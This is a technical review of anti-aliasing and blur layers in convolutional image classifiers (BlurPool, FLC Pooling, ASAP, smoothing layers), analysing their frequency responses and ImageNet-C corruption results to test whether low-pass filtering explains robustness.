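An ordinary ResNet-50 gives two shifted copies of the same photograph different labels about 11% of the time. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) traced this instability to aliasing in the layers that reduce resolution. One such layer is max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window. With windows of two values and a step (stride) of two, it turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one position, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1.

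Zhang's repair starts by splitting max pooling into two operations. The first takes the maximum at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 if the row wraps around at its end. The second keeps every second value, and only this one causes the trouble. BlurPool puts a blur between them:

$$\mathrm{MaxPool}_{k,s}=\mathrm{Subsample}_s\circ\mathrm{Max}_k\;\rightarrow\;\mathrm{Subsample}_s\circ\mathrm{Blur}_m\circ\mathrm{Max}_k=\mathrm{BlurPool}_{m,s}\circ\mathrm{Max}_k .$$

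Here $k$ is the window size, $s$ the stride and $m$ the width of the blur. The operation on the right runs first. With the weights ¼, ½, ¼, the row of maxima becomes 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and repeats. Subsampling then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 from one starting point and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 from the other, so the two outputs are much closer than without the blur.

The frequencies show where the improvement comes from. At position $n$, counting from 0, the row of maxima equals

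$$0.75-0.5\cos(\pi n/2)-0.25\cos(\pi n).$$

Subsampling without blur turns the fastest wave, the last term, into a constant of −0.25 or +0.25, depending on the starting point, so the mean of the output is 0.5 or 1, respectively. The blur removes this wave completely, so the mean is 0.75 for both starting points. The two outputs still differ because the blur only halves the wave at π/2, the fastest wave the coarser grid can hold.

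A strided convolution computes its weighted sum only at every second position, and so it combines filtering and subsampling in one layer. Zhang changes it to compute the sum everywhere, applies the usual non-linearity (ReLU, which sets negative values to zero) and then blurs and subsamples:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\circ\mathrm{Conv}_{k,s}\;\rightarrow\;\mathrm{BlurPool}_{m,s}\circ\mathrm{ReLU}\circ\mathrm{Conv}_{k,1}.$$

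Average pooling is already a blur followed by subsampling, although a weak one, so BlurPool simply replaces it:

$$\mathrm{AvgPool}_{k,s}\;\rightarrow\;\mathrm{BlurPool}_{m,s}.$$

A convolution with stride 1 computes four times as many outputs as one with stride 2. This would take a lot of computation at full image resolution, so Zhang leaves the first strided convolution of ResNet unfiltered. ResNet-50 halves its resolution five times, from 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7, and BlurPool covers only the last four steps. This is a reasonable compromise for shift stability, but it is a serious gap for the low-pass account, because noise is easiest to separate from the picture in the first layer, where the network has only its own learned filters.

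In some of Zhang's smaller experiments, with a VGG network (an older convolutional design) on CIFAR-10, blurring with a seven-value kernel before taking the maximum instead of after it lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 92.6%. When training could adjust the blur weights, accuracy held but predictions became less stable when images were shifted, so a fixed kernel is the better choice.

Zhang also tested whether the learned filters sharpen the feature maps again and cancel the blur, by measuring how much each filter varies from one weight to the next. The filters became smoother after the blur was added, and stronger blur made them smoother still. The total filtering in a trained network may therefore exceed that of the added kernels. Even the widest kernel added only about 12% to the time for a forward pass.

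### Three kernels and the noise they leave

On ImageNet, Zhang compared three kernels, [1, 1], [1, 2, 1] and [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], each divided by its sum. They belong to one family. The first averages two neighbours, and its response to a wave of frequency ω is

$$\tfrac12\left(1+e^{-i\omega}\right)=e^{-i\omega/2}\cos(\omega/2).$$

The exponential only shifts the wave by half a position, so the strength of the response is cos(ω/2). Applying [1, 1] twice gives [1, 2, 1], and four times gives [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]. Responses multiply when filters are applied in sequence, so the two longer kernels have responses of cos²(ω/2) and cos⁴(ω/2). All three leave a constant signal unchanged and remove the wave at π.

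In two dimensions, the blur runs along the rows and then along the columns. For [1, 2, 1] this amounts to a 3 by 3 grid of weights:

$$\frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\2&4&2\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

As with attention weights, the share of independent noise energy that remains is the sum of the squared weights. The squares of the nine numbers in the grid add up to 36, so the share is 36/16², or 14%. The same calculation gives 25% for [1, 1] and 7.5% for [1, 4, 6, 4, 1].

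Some of the noise that survives the blur has frequencies above π/2, which turn into false low frequencies when the network halves the resolution. The last column of the table gives this share, calculated by integrating the squared response over those frequencies. Without blur, it would be 75%.

| Kernel | Response at π/4 | Response at π/2 | Response at 3π/4 | Noise energy left in 2D | Share of that noise that aliases |
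|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1] | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 25% | 33% |
| [1, 2, 1] | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 14% | 15% |
| [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 7.5% | 3% |

The longest kernel removes the most noise and almost all aliasing, but it also reduces the amplitude of a wave at π/4 by 27%, even though the coarser grid could easily represent that wave. This loss did little harm to clean accuracy. All three kernels raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 by 0.7 to 0.9 points, and the longest raised it most.

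The noise figures are best cases, because they apply only when the noise at neighbouring positions is unrelated. After a convolution with overlapping windows, neighbouring values share much of their noise, so averaging removes less of it. If two neighbours carry identical noise, averaging them with [1, 1] removes none.

### Before or after the non-linearity

Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, objected to where Zhang puts the blur in a strided convolution. The ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, so it creates new high frequencies, and these do no harm until the next subsampling step. In Zhang's version the subsampling moves behind the ReLU, and the blur has to remove the new frequencies at once, along with detail that later layers could have used. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave the subsampling ahead of the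 ReLU, where the original network has it, and filter immediately before it:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\circ\mathrm{Subsample}_s\circ\mathrm{Blur}_m\circ\mathrm{Conv}_{k,1}.$$

They call this arrangement a post-filter because the blur follows the trainable convolution. They also tried a pre-filter, which blurs before the convolution, and attribute the post-filter's better results to smoother gradients during training. That explanation is doubtful for a single convolution because, away from the borders, both orders compute the same function of the weights and so have the same gradients. Consistent with this, the best accuracy with filtered skip connections was 77.14% for the pre-filter and 77.15% for the post-filter. Order does matter for max pooling, because it is not a weighted sum. A three-value filter gave 76.00% accuracy before the maximum and 76.56% after it.

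Their second change was to filter only where the network cannot learn to do so itself. They trace back from each subsampling step to the last non-linearity or skip (residual) connection before it, and look at the filters in between. In a ResNet, the skip connections contain a 1×1 convolution with stride 2 wherever the resolution drops. A filter of size one multiplies every frequency by the same factor, so it can't be a low-pass filter, and the stride discards three of every four positions. The network's first convolution is 7×7, which is wide enough that training can turn it into a low-pass filter.

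The table gives ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet-50 with three-value post-filters in different places.

| Where the filter goes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 76.49 |
| Strided skip connections | 77.15 |
| Strided convolutions inside blocks | 76.88 |
| Max pooling | 76.56 |
| First convolution | 76.10 |
| All layers | 73.91 |

Filtering the skip connections, the max pooling and the strided convolutions inside blocks together raised accuracy to 77.47%. Heavier blurring, with seven-value filters both before and after every layer, lowered it to 61.52%.

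These results concern clean accuracy, and the best places to add blur may be different in a test of the low-pass account. The first convolution is the clearest case. Blurring there lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points, but it acts on the noise before anything else has changed it. A 7×7 filter could learn to suppress noise without added blur, but training on clean photographs does little to encourage this. A network built for this test should therefore have a version with a blurred first convolution, even though neither Zhang nor Vasconcelos and colleagues blur that layer.

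If the aim is to remove noise, a short calculation supports blurring before the ReLU. Suppose activations that would be zero on a clean image receive independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The ReLU removes the negative values, which raises the average output from zero to 0.40σ. Because this offset is the same at every position, a blur after the ReLU does not reduce it. Blurring with [1, 2, 1] before the ReLU reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.375σ and the offset to 0.15σ. Max pooling also creates an offset, because the largest of several noisy values tends to lie above their mean. This reasoning suggests that the post-filter fits the low-pass account better than Zhang's order does, at least for activations near zero.

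The kernel formulas in Vasconcelos and colleagues' appendix contain a misprint that matters to anyone checking an implementation. The transform of [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] should be 6 + 8 cos ω + 2 cos 2ω, which equals 16 cos⁴(ω/2). The printed version has cos ω instead of cos 2ω, so it is not zero at ω = π, as it should be.

### Pooling in the frequency domain

Short kernels reduce aliasing but never remove it. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by reducing the resolution in the frequency domain. Its layer, FLC Pooling, takes the Fourier transform of each feature map, keeps the central half of the frequencies along each axis and transforms the result back. The new map is half as wide and half as high, and it contains every original frequency below π/2 at full strength and none above. The method requires no choice of kernel, and an ordinary convolution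 would need an infinitely wide filter to get the same result.

FLC Pooling keeps a quarter of the frequencies and so a quarter of the energy of independent noise. The [1, 1] kernel leaves the same amount, and both longer kernels leave less. A layer can therefore be free of aliasing and still be a mediocre noise filter. Grabinski and colleagues argue that removing aliasing is not enough for robustness, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images FLC Pooling alone raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

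The sharp cut-off produces ripples next to edges, which in one example surround the head of a zebra. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, address this by fading out the higher frequencies before cutting. Their layer, ASAP, multiplies the spectrum by a Hamming window, a standard bell-shaped curve, and then crops it as FLC Pooling does. They also transpose the map before every other Fourier transform, because repeated transforms had slowly shifted the picture to one side.

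If the window spans the whole spectrum, as their order of steps implies, the response along one axis is

$$H(\omega)=\tfrac{25}{46}+\tfrac{21}{46}\cos\omega\quad\text{for }|\omega|<\pi/2,$$

and zero above. The response of [1, 2, 1] is ½ + ½ cos ω, which is nearly the same curve. ASAP is therefore close to a [1, 2, 1] blur with its aliasing removed, and it leaves about 13% of the noise energy where [1, 2, 1] leaves 14%. The response still drops from 0.54 to zero at the cut-off, so some rippling should remain, although Grabinski and colleagues report that it disappears in their test images.

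On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, their measure of aliasing averaged 0.26 for max pooling, 0.17 for plain subsampling and zero for both frequency-domain layers. They also conclude that ASAP preserves an image's power spectrum better than FLC Pooling, since the average difference from the original was 185 for ASAP and 240 for FLC Pooling. Those averages have standard deviations of more than 27,000, so they are weak evidence about which layer is better.

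### Smoothing layers

A smoothing layer blurs without subsampling, which brings it closer to what attention does. Park and Kim (2021), in *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles*, define it as

$$\mathrm{Smooth}=\mathrm{Blur}\circ\mathrm{Prob},\qquad \mathrm{Prob}=\mathrm{ReLU}\circ\tanh_\tau,\qquad \tanh_\tau(z)=\tau\tanh(z/\tau),$$

with τ = 10. Prob bounds the activations. Negative values become zero, small positive values hardly change and large ones level off, so that 2 becomes 1.97, 10 becomes 7.6 and nothing exceeds 10. Blur then replaces each value by the average of a 2 by 2 block, moving one position at a time. A smoothing layer goes before each downsampling step, at the end of a stage (a run of blocks that share one resolution).

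Park and Kim interpret each bounded activation as an unnormalised probability that some feature is present at that position. Their voting explanation relies on this interpretation, and their later paper on transformers extends it to self-attention. A 2 by 2 blur gives each of four neighbours a fixed weight of one quarter, whereas attention weights depend on the image. A blur layer therefore separates the effect of averaging from that of image-dependent weights, which is what testing the low-pass account requires.

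Prob complicates the test, however, because it protects against noise even without the blur. Suppose three of four neighbouring activations are 1 and noise has pushed the fourth to 100. A plain average gives 25.8. If Prob is applied first, the values become roughly 1, 1, 1 and 10, and the average is 3.2. Most of that protection comes from the bound, which acts on each position separately and so is not a low-pass filter. If a network with smoothing layers resists impulse noise, the cause may therefore be the bound rather than the blur.

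Park and Kim tested the two parts separately on clean CIFAR-100 images, using networks with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random activations and averages the predictions of many runs. A ResNet-18 reached 77.3% accuracy without either part, 77.7% with Prob, 78.6% with the blur and 78.9% with both. The blur therefore accounts for most of the gain in this network. But the stages of a standard ResNet already end with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, and a ReLU. Park and Kim argue that these two operations have much of the same effect as Prob. In a version of VGG-16 that places both operations before each convolution, the blur made predictions worse on its own but improved them when combined with Prob.

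From this they conclude that BlurPool also improves accuracy because of the combination of blur and activation, not anti-aliasing. Their experiments show that the benefit of blur depends on the operation before it. They don't rule out that less aliasing also helps, since blurring before downsampling reduces aliasing. A robustness test with smoothing layers should include a network with Prob alone and a standard ResNet with blur alone.

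The number and position of the smoothing layers also have to be chosen. Park and Kim added a single smoothing layer to a ResNet-18 and found that clean performance improved most when the layer followed the third of four stages. It improved least after the fourth, where the network already averages the whole feature map before classifying. If the low-pass account is right, smoothing in early layers should protect most against noise, so a test needs one version with smoothing only after the first stage and another with smoothing only after the third.

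### Aliasing and noise as separate targets

BlurPool is designed to prevent aliasing, so its ideal filter passes frequencies below π/2 and removes those above. If low-pass filtering explains the robustness of vision transformers, they must remove high-frequency noise whether or not it would have aliased. Attention in a standard vision transformer does not change the number of tokens, so any filtering it does cannot be anti-aliasing. A convolutional network that imitates this filtering should also blur between downsampling steps, and it may have to blur more strongly than preventing aliasing requires.

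Most blur layers both remove noise and reduce aliasing, so a gain in robustness from BlurPool could come from either. Two comparisons help to separate these effects. A [1, 1] blur and FLC Pooling both leave 25% of the energy of independent noise, but a third of the remaining noise is aliased with [1, 1] and none with FLC Pooling. The two networks should resist noise about equally well if the gain comes from noise removal, while FLC Pooling should do better if it comes from reduced aliasing. The same comparison can be made between [1, 2, 1] and ASAP, which leave 14% and 13% of the noise energy. This second comparison is cleaner because the two filters also treat frequencies below π/2 almost identically, whereas FLC Pooling preserves more detail there than [1, 1] does.

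The opposite comparison keeps aliasing at zero and varies the noise. One network uses FLC Pooling alone, and the other adds stride-1 blurs between its downsampling steps. Aliasing in the downsampling layers can't explain any difference in robustness between them. The voting effect that Park and Kim describe still could, so the comparison still needs a separate error for each corruption.

### Checking the blur before testing robustness

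Adding blur does not guarantee that the trained network as a whole filters more, because later layers can restore high frequencies. Zhang's finding that learned filters become smoother is reassuring, but it comes from a small network on small images. Before testing robustness, researchers should therefore confirm that the blurred network's Δ log amplitude has moved from the plain convolutional network's value towards the transformer's.

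In a partial precedent, Park and Kim compared the spectra of feature maps at the end of the first stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Monte Carlo dropout had added noise at frequencies above about 0.3π, and the smoothing layer removed it. They did not compare the result with a transformer, and measuring a single stage does not show what later layers do.

All three kernels have zero response at π, so directly after a blur at stride 1 the amplitude there is almost nil and its logarithm drops towards minus infinity, however weak the blur is at other frequencies. A reading there only confirms that the layer exists. It makes more sense to measure at the end of each stage, after several convolutions that may have restored high frequencies. To check the layer itself, one can read the spectrum at π/2 on the diagonal, where the natural log of the amplitude should fall by 0.69 for [1, 1], 1.39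 for [1, 2, 1] and 2.77 for [1, 4, 6, 4, 1].

Differences in resolution can also make comparisons misleading. Halving the resolution of a feature map changes the meaning of π, because a frequency of π on the new grid corresponds to π/2 on the old one. Values from grids of different sizes are therefore not comparable. The comparison is fairest at the ResNet-50 stage with 14 by 14 positions, which matches the token grid of a transformer with 16-pixel patches.

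If Δ log amplitude at the end of this stage is −2 in the plain network and −3 in the blurred one, and −4 after the transformer's last attention layer, the blur has closed half the gap between the plain network and the transformer. If the blur closes almost none of the gap, a failure to improve robustness isn't evidence against the low-pass explanation, because the blur has barely increased the filtering. If the value goes well past the transformer's, a weaker kernel or fewer blur layers would make a fairer match. A second set of measurements, taken on the difference between the feature maps of a noisy image and its clean original, shows directly how much of the noise each network has removed by the 14 by 14 grid.

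## Corruption error with anti-aliased downsampling

BlurPool lowers the mCE of a ResNet-50 by about 3 points. The filters in the later design by Vasconcelos and colleagues lower it by about 1.4 points. That design's apparent gain is about twice BlurPool's, but most of it comes from different training code. Most of these measurements date from 2019 to 2023 and come from ResNets trained with the recipes of the time, so the scores themselves are out of date, but the differences between networks with and without blur are still informative.

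### BlurPool by kernel

Zhang tested ResNet-50 with each of the three kernels on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-P, a companion set of short clips in which one photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. The flip rate is how often the predicted label changes between consecutive frames.

| Kernel | Clean error (%) | mCE | Mean error, 15 corruptions (%) | Mean error, 3 noises (%) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
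| None | 23.8 | 76.4 | 60.6 | 71.3 | 7.92 |
| [1, 1] | 23.2 | 75.2 | 59.5 | 68.2 | 7.72 |
| [1, 2, 1] | 23.2 | 73.7 | 58.4 | 66.4 | 7.05 |
| [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 23.0 | 73.4 | 58.1 | 66.9 | 6.90 |

With the longest kernel, mean error on corrupted images falls by 2.4 points and clean error by 0.9. Better overall accuracy could therefore account for more than a third of the improvement on corrupted images, leaving about 1.5 points of extra robustness. In a ResNet-50 ablation from *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020), anti-aliased downsampling also improved mCE more than clean accuracy.

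The gains are largest roughly where low-pass filtering would be expected to help most. Converted to corruption error, the gains with the longest kernel are 4.5 to 5.3 points on the three noises, 6.2 on pixelation and 5.7 on JPEG compression. Pixelation and JPEG both add sharp block edges, which a blur can soften. The other gains are all below 4 points, and results on motion blur and elastic distortion get very slightly worse. But fog and contrast improve by 3.4 and 3.7 points, even though both corruptions are mostly low-frequency. When Yin and colleagues put a low-pass filter in front of a ResNet-50, its results on both got much worse.

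Stronger blur also stops helping against noise sooner than expected. In the ideal case, the longest kernel leaves only about half as much noise energy as [1, 2, 1], yet its error on noisy images is half a point higher. Lost detail doesn't obviously explain this, since the network with the longest kernel also has the lowest clean error. The difference may be chance, because Zhang's table gives no spread between training runs. The same network's small lead in mCE comes mainly from pixelation and fog. The table also lists identical errors, to two decimals, for [1, 1] and [1, 2, 1] on pixelation and JPEG, which looks like a copying mistake that would also affect the averages.

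On ImageNet-P, BlurPool's longest kernel reduces label flips by 22% when the image shifts, by 14% to 17% when it rotates, tilts or changes scale, and by about 12% under noise. With the weakest blur, [1, 1], flips under shifts fall by 9%, but the flip rate under Gaussian noise stays at 14%, even though each blur should remove three quarters of the energy of independent noise. BlurPool therefore stabilises predictions most under shifts, which it was designed to handle.

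Zhang trained the blurred networks on the standard PyTorch schedule and compared them with publicly available ResNet-50 weights. The baseline therefore came from a separate training run, though the recipe was nominally the same.

### The fog result and the missing baseline

Vasconcelos et al. (2021) compared their networks with two older results, a published ResNet-50 with a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 and BlurPool with 73.4. Filtering only the strided skip connections gives an mCE of 70.9. Filtering the skip connections, the max pooling and the strided convolutions inside blocks gives 70.0. Relative to the published ResNet-50, this best combination lowers mCE by 6.7 points, about twice the reduction from BlurPool.

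The fog results raise doubts about the low-pass account. The published ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 66 on fog and BlurPool has 63, while all six filtered networks have 50 or 51. Their improvement is larger on fog than on any other corruption, including noise. The low-pass account does not explain why removing high frequencies should help most against a corruption that consists mainly of low frequencies.

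*An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, includes a ResNet-50 trained in the same code for the same 90 epochs, without added filters. Its mCE is 71.4 and its error on fog is 50. The 2021 tables omit this row but include an unfiltered network trained for 180 epochs, which has an mCE of 71.2 and a fog error of 51. Something other than the filters therefore accounts for the entire improvement on fog and for 5.3 points of the 6.7-point reduction in mCE.

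The table below gives corruption errors for both pairs of networks. The filtered network is the best combination.

| Corruption | Published ResNet-50 | BlurPool | Change | Unfiltered, 2020 code | Filtered, 2020 code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 73 | −7 | 69 | 68 | −1 |
| Shot noise | 82 | 74 | −8 | 71 | 70 | −1 |
| Impulse noise | 83 | 76 | −7 | 71 | 70 | −1 |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 74 | −1 | 73 | 72 | −1 |
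| Frosted glass blur | 89 | 86 | −3 | 88 | 85 | −3 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 78 | 0 | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 77 | −3 | 78 | 75 | −3 |
| Snow | 78 | 77 | −1 | 73 | 72 | −1 |
| Frost | 75 | 72 | −3 | 69 | 62 | −7 |
| Fog | 66 | 63 | −3 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Brightness | 57 | 56 | −1 | 54 | 52 | −2 |
| Contrast | 71 | 68 | −3 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Elastic transformation | 85 | 86 | +1 | 82 | 81 | −1 |
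| Pixelation | 77 | 71 | −6 | 80 | 81 | +1 |
| JPEG compression | 77 | 71 | −6 | 67 | 66 | −1 |
| mCE | 76.7 | 73.4 | −3.3 | 71.4 | 70.0 | −1.4 |
| Clean error (%) | 23.9 | 23.0 | −0.9 | 23.5 | 22.5 | −1.0 |

In the left half of the table, BlurPool gains 7 or 8 points on noise, 6 on pixelation and JPEG, and 3 or less elsewhere, as we would expect if it removes noise. The gain on noise shrinks to about 5 points in Zhang's own comparison because the unfiltered ResNet-50 that Zhang tested already did better on noise than the published one.

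The right half does not show this pattern. Noise improves by 1 point, no more than snow or elastic distortion, and pixelation gets slightly worse. Frost accounts for more than a third of the total gain. Its error of 62 may be due to chance, since none of the other five filtered networks gets below 67 on frost. If frost had improved by 1 point, as snow did, mCE would have improved by about 1 point instead of 1.4.

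Most of the remaining improvement could come from better accuracy in general. Multiplying the changes in the last column by AlexNet's error rates gives a fall of about 1 percentage point in the average error on corrupted images, and clean error falls by the same amount. On this evidence, the filters make the network somewhat better at classifying images but give it little or no special resistance to corruption.

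Switching codebases shifted mCE more than BlurPool did, and neither version of the paper explains why the same architecture scores so differently in the two codebases. Clean error differs by only 0.4 points, but in the newer code, error is 11 or 12 points lower on noise, 10 points lower on JPEG and 3 points higher on pixelation. The cause could be how each codebase crops and resizes images, or how it generates the corrupted ones, but this is a guess.

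The BlurPool row comes from Zhang's network, which was not trained in this code. The unfiltered network in the newer code also beats BlurPool, with a corruption error of 71.4 against 73.4, so the comparison doesn't support the conclusion that filtering the skip connections alone is enough to beat BlurPool.

### Which filter positions help

Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured the filter positions separately. All of these networks share the same code and 90-epoch schedule.

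| Filtered layers | mCE | Mean corruption error, 3 noises | Clean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 70.3 | 23.5 |
| Strided skip connections | 70.9 | 69.3 | 22.9 |
| Max pooling | 72.0 | 71.7 | 23.4 |
| Strided convolutions inside blocks | 71.6 | 71.3 | 23.2 |
| Skip connections and block convolutions | 70.9 | 70.7 | 22.5 |
| Skip connections and max pooling | 71.2 | 71.3 | 22.9 |
| All three | 70.0 | 69.3 | 22.5 |

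Filtering only the skip connections improves the network by half a point. Filtering only the max pooling makes it worse, and filtering only the block convolutions makes it slightly worse. These last two results contradict the paper's conclusion that anti-aliasing did not degrade performance in any setting tested.

The max-pooling result does not fit the low-pass account well. Max pooling comes right after the first convolution, so its filter is the earliest of the three and should remove noise most easily, but the error on noise rises by more than a point. However, the differences between rows are small and not very consistent. Adding a max-pooling filter raises mCE by 0.3 when only the skip connections have filters, but lowers it by 0.9 when the block convolutions have them too. Vasconcelos and colleagues trained three networks for each row and tested the one with the median clean accuracy,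 so the table does not show how much mCE varies between runs, and a difference of half a point may be due to chance.

The preprint also states that filters in layers that do not subsample harm robustness, but it reports only clean accuracy for such networks, which drops steeply when every convolution has a blur. A heavily blurred network could have a high clean error and still lose less accuracy than an ordinary one when noise is added. Neither version of the paper gives an ImageNet-C score for this design, although it is the closest to what the low-pass account calls for.

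### Filters combined with data augmentation

The evidence for the filters is stronger when training includes data augmentation. Vasconcelos and colleagues used RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations, such as rotation, to the training images. They removed the operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, because these overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. All the networks in the next table trained for 180 epochs, and the filtered one has filters in all three positions. Each row for a group of corruptions gives the average corruption error for that group.

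| | No augmentation, no filters | RandAugment | RandAugment and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 71.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Blur | 78.3 | 79.0 | 76.3 |
| Weather | 61.5 | 57.8 | 55.8 |
| Digital | 73.8 | 71.8 | 69.5 |
| mCE | 71.2 | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| Clean error (%) | 22.6 | 22.8 | 21.6 |

Augmentation cuts the average error on noise by 12 points without any added blur. The filters then lower mCE by another 1.9 points. That gain comes from frosted glass blur (6 points), zoom blur and pixelation (4 each), and fog and JPEG (3 each), with none from noise. If the filters worked by removing noise, the error on noise should have fallen most.

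Augmentation still left plenty of room for the filters to reduce the error on noise. ANT, which trains a classifier on noise produced by a second network to mislead it, lowers the corruption error of a ResNet-50 on the three noises to about 40. This counts against a reply that a supporter of the low-pass account could make, that augmentation had already solved the noise problem.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with Swish, a similar function with a smooth bend instead of a sharp corner. Their best network combines Swish, RandAugment and filters in all three positions, and has an mCE of 64.9 and a clean error of 21.2%. Without the filters, the mCE is 66.9. Here the filters do reduce the error on noise, by a little over 1 point, while they reduce the error on pixelation by 6.

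Without augmentation, the filters seem to improve clean accuracy less as training gets longer. The gain is about 1 point after 90 epochs but only 0.4 points after 180 (from 77.36% to 77.76%). An unfiltered network trained for 180 epochs has nearly the same clean error as the best filtered network trained for 90. Vasconcelos and colleagues give no ImageNet-C score for a filtered network trained for 180 epochs without augmentation, so it is unclear whether the 1.4-point improvement in mCE would persist with longer training.

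### Aliasing as a rival explanation

Less aliasing could explain these gains without any noise removal. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) gives a formula for what subsampling does to the spectrum $V$ of a feature map. Along one axis, when the network keeps every second value, the formula becomes

$$V_\downarrow(\omega)=\tfrac12\big[V(\omega)+V(\omega-\pi)\big].$$

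The first term is the original spectrum, and the second is a copy, shifted by π, that lands on top of it.

A wave at 0.9π therefore also shows up at 0.1π, and a wave at 0.6π shows up at 0.4π. Because frequencies between π/2 and π map onto the whole range between 0 and π/2, the shifted copy can disturb every frequency that the coarser grid can hold.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that aliasing damages all frequencies and could hurt a classifier in two ways. The network may learn to rely on aliasing patterns that happen to go with certain labels in the training images, and these patterns change when a corruption changes the image's spectrum. Aliasing may also spoil useful features during training, so that the network never learns them. If so, preventing aliasing should improve accuracy on clean photographs and on corruptions of every frequency, including fog.

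Gains on noise could come from either removing noise or preventing aliasing, because noise can alias too. Clean images and low-frequency corruptions are a better test, because preventing aliasing might help on them, but removing noise should not. The augmented networks' results fit the aliasing explanation better, since the filters lowered clean error by 1.2 points and fog error by 3 points but did not change error on noise. BlurPool's results are mixed, with the largest gains on noise, pixelation and JPEG, and smaller gains on clean images, fog and contrast.

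*How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) found aliasing in the intermediate layers of an ordinary image classifier, although the classifier could in principle have learned filters to prevent it. The paper also found, in another experiment, that overlap between channels helped a network tell different oscillations apart. A wave that is ambiguous in one channel may be recoverable from others, so the presence of aliasing doesn't show how much harm it does.

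Vasconcelos and colleagues divided the frequencies of the test images into 16 bands and removed one band at a time. The network with anti-aliasing filters was more accurate than the baseline whichever band was removed. The network with RandAugment alone beat the baseline only when the lowest frequencies were removed, and the network with both did best. They take this as evidence that preventing aliasing helps at all frequencies. But the filtered network was already 0.4 points more accurate on complete images, and a general advantage of that size would also appear whichever band was removed. The experiment also didn't measure aliasing inside the network.

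An experiment in the 2020 preprint separates the two explanations more directly. It uses ResNet-18 networks for few-shot classification, in which a network must learn new categories from a handful of examples. The images come from eight datasets and measure only 84 by 84 pixels. With the usual stride of 2 in the first convolution, average accuracy was 75.3%. The best blur before that convolution raised it to 77.0%, but changing the stride to 1 without any blur raised it to 77.9%. A stride of 1 prevents aliasing in that layer without filtering, so noise removal can't explain the improvement. The benefit was small or absent for the two datasets whose images had needed little or no shrinking beforehand, which also fits the aliasing explanation.

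However, a stride of 1 also gives the next layers four times as many positions, and this extra detail may explain the improvement. The images were also not corrupted. Repeating the change on ImageNet-C, with and without an added blur, would show how much of the robustness gain depends on low-pass filtering.

EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, has 3×3 filters in the layers where ResNet-50 has 1×1 filters, so it can learn some anti-aliasing. Adding anti-aliasing filters raised its clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, compared with 1 point for ResNet-50, as the aliasing explanation predicts. The results with Swish fit this explanation less well. With neither augmentation nor added filters, the network with Swish had an mCE of 71.6, slightly worse than the 71.2 with ReLU, although it should alias less because Swish's smooth bend creates weaker high frequencies than ReLU's corner.

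### FLC Pooling and ASAP

If aliasing is the main problem, the two layers that remove it completely should do better than BlurPool. In the ASAP paper, Grabinski and colleagues report ImageNet-C results as average accuracy, so higher is better.

| Network | Clean, ordinary (%) | Clean, ASAP (%) | Corrupted, ordinary (%) | Corrupted, FLC Pooling (%) | Corrupted, ASAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
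| ResNet-18 | 69.56 | 69.53 | 34.37 | 40.19 | 40.33 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.85 | 77.12 | 40.80 | 50.51 | 50.76 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.25 | 78.11 | 46.09 | 52.91 | 53.13 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 78.29 | 79.68 | 45.23 | 48.48 | 48.99 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.36 | 66.83 | 34.13 | 34.70 | 35.10 |

The 10-point gain for ResNet-50 is four times BlurPool's, but the pooling layer probably does not account for all of it. The ordinary networks use downloadable PyTorch weights, while Grabinski and colleagues trained the others themselves, one network per design. Their MobileNet-v2 lost more than 4 points of clean accuracy, which suggests that the two sets of networks were trained differently. On CIFAR-10, all networks were trained with the same settings, and each result is an average over five runs. ASAP raised accuracy on corrupted images there by 0.2 to 3.2 points.

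The size of the gain is also hard to believe because ASAP has almost the same frequency response as the [1, 2, 1] blur, apart from the missing aliasing. Zhang's ResNet-50 with that blur classifies 41.7% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 50.8% for ASAP. In the ideal case, only 15% of the noise that gets through [1, 2, 1] is aliased. Removing this aliased noise would have to add 9 points, although the whole blur added only about 2. The ASAP score also corresponds to an mCE of roughly 62, slightly better than ANT's 63.0, even though ANT trains specifically against noise. Different training code is a more likely explanation, since it shifted mCE by more than 5 points in work by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

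The training setup can also change how much FLC Pooling appears to help. When Grabinski and colleagues introduced the layer, it gained only 0.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The ASAP paper tested it in the same type of 18-layer ResNet with different training settings, and it gained 2.7 points.

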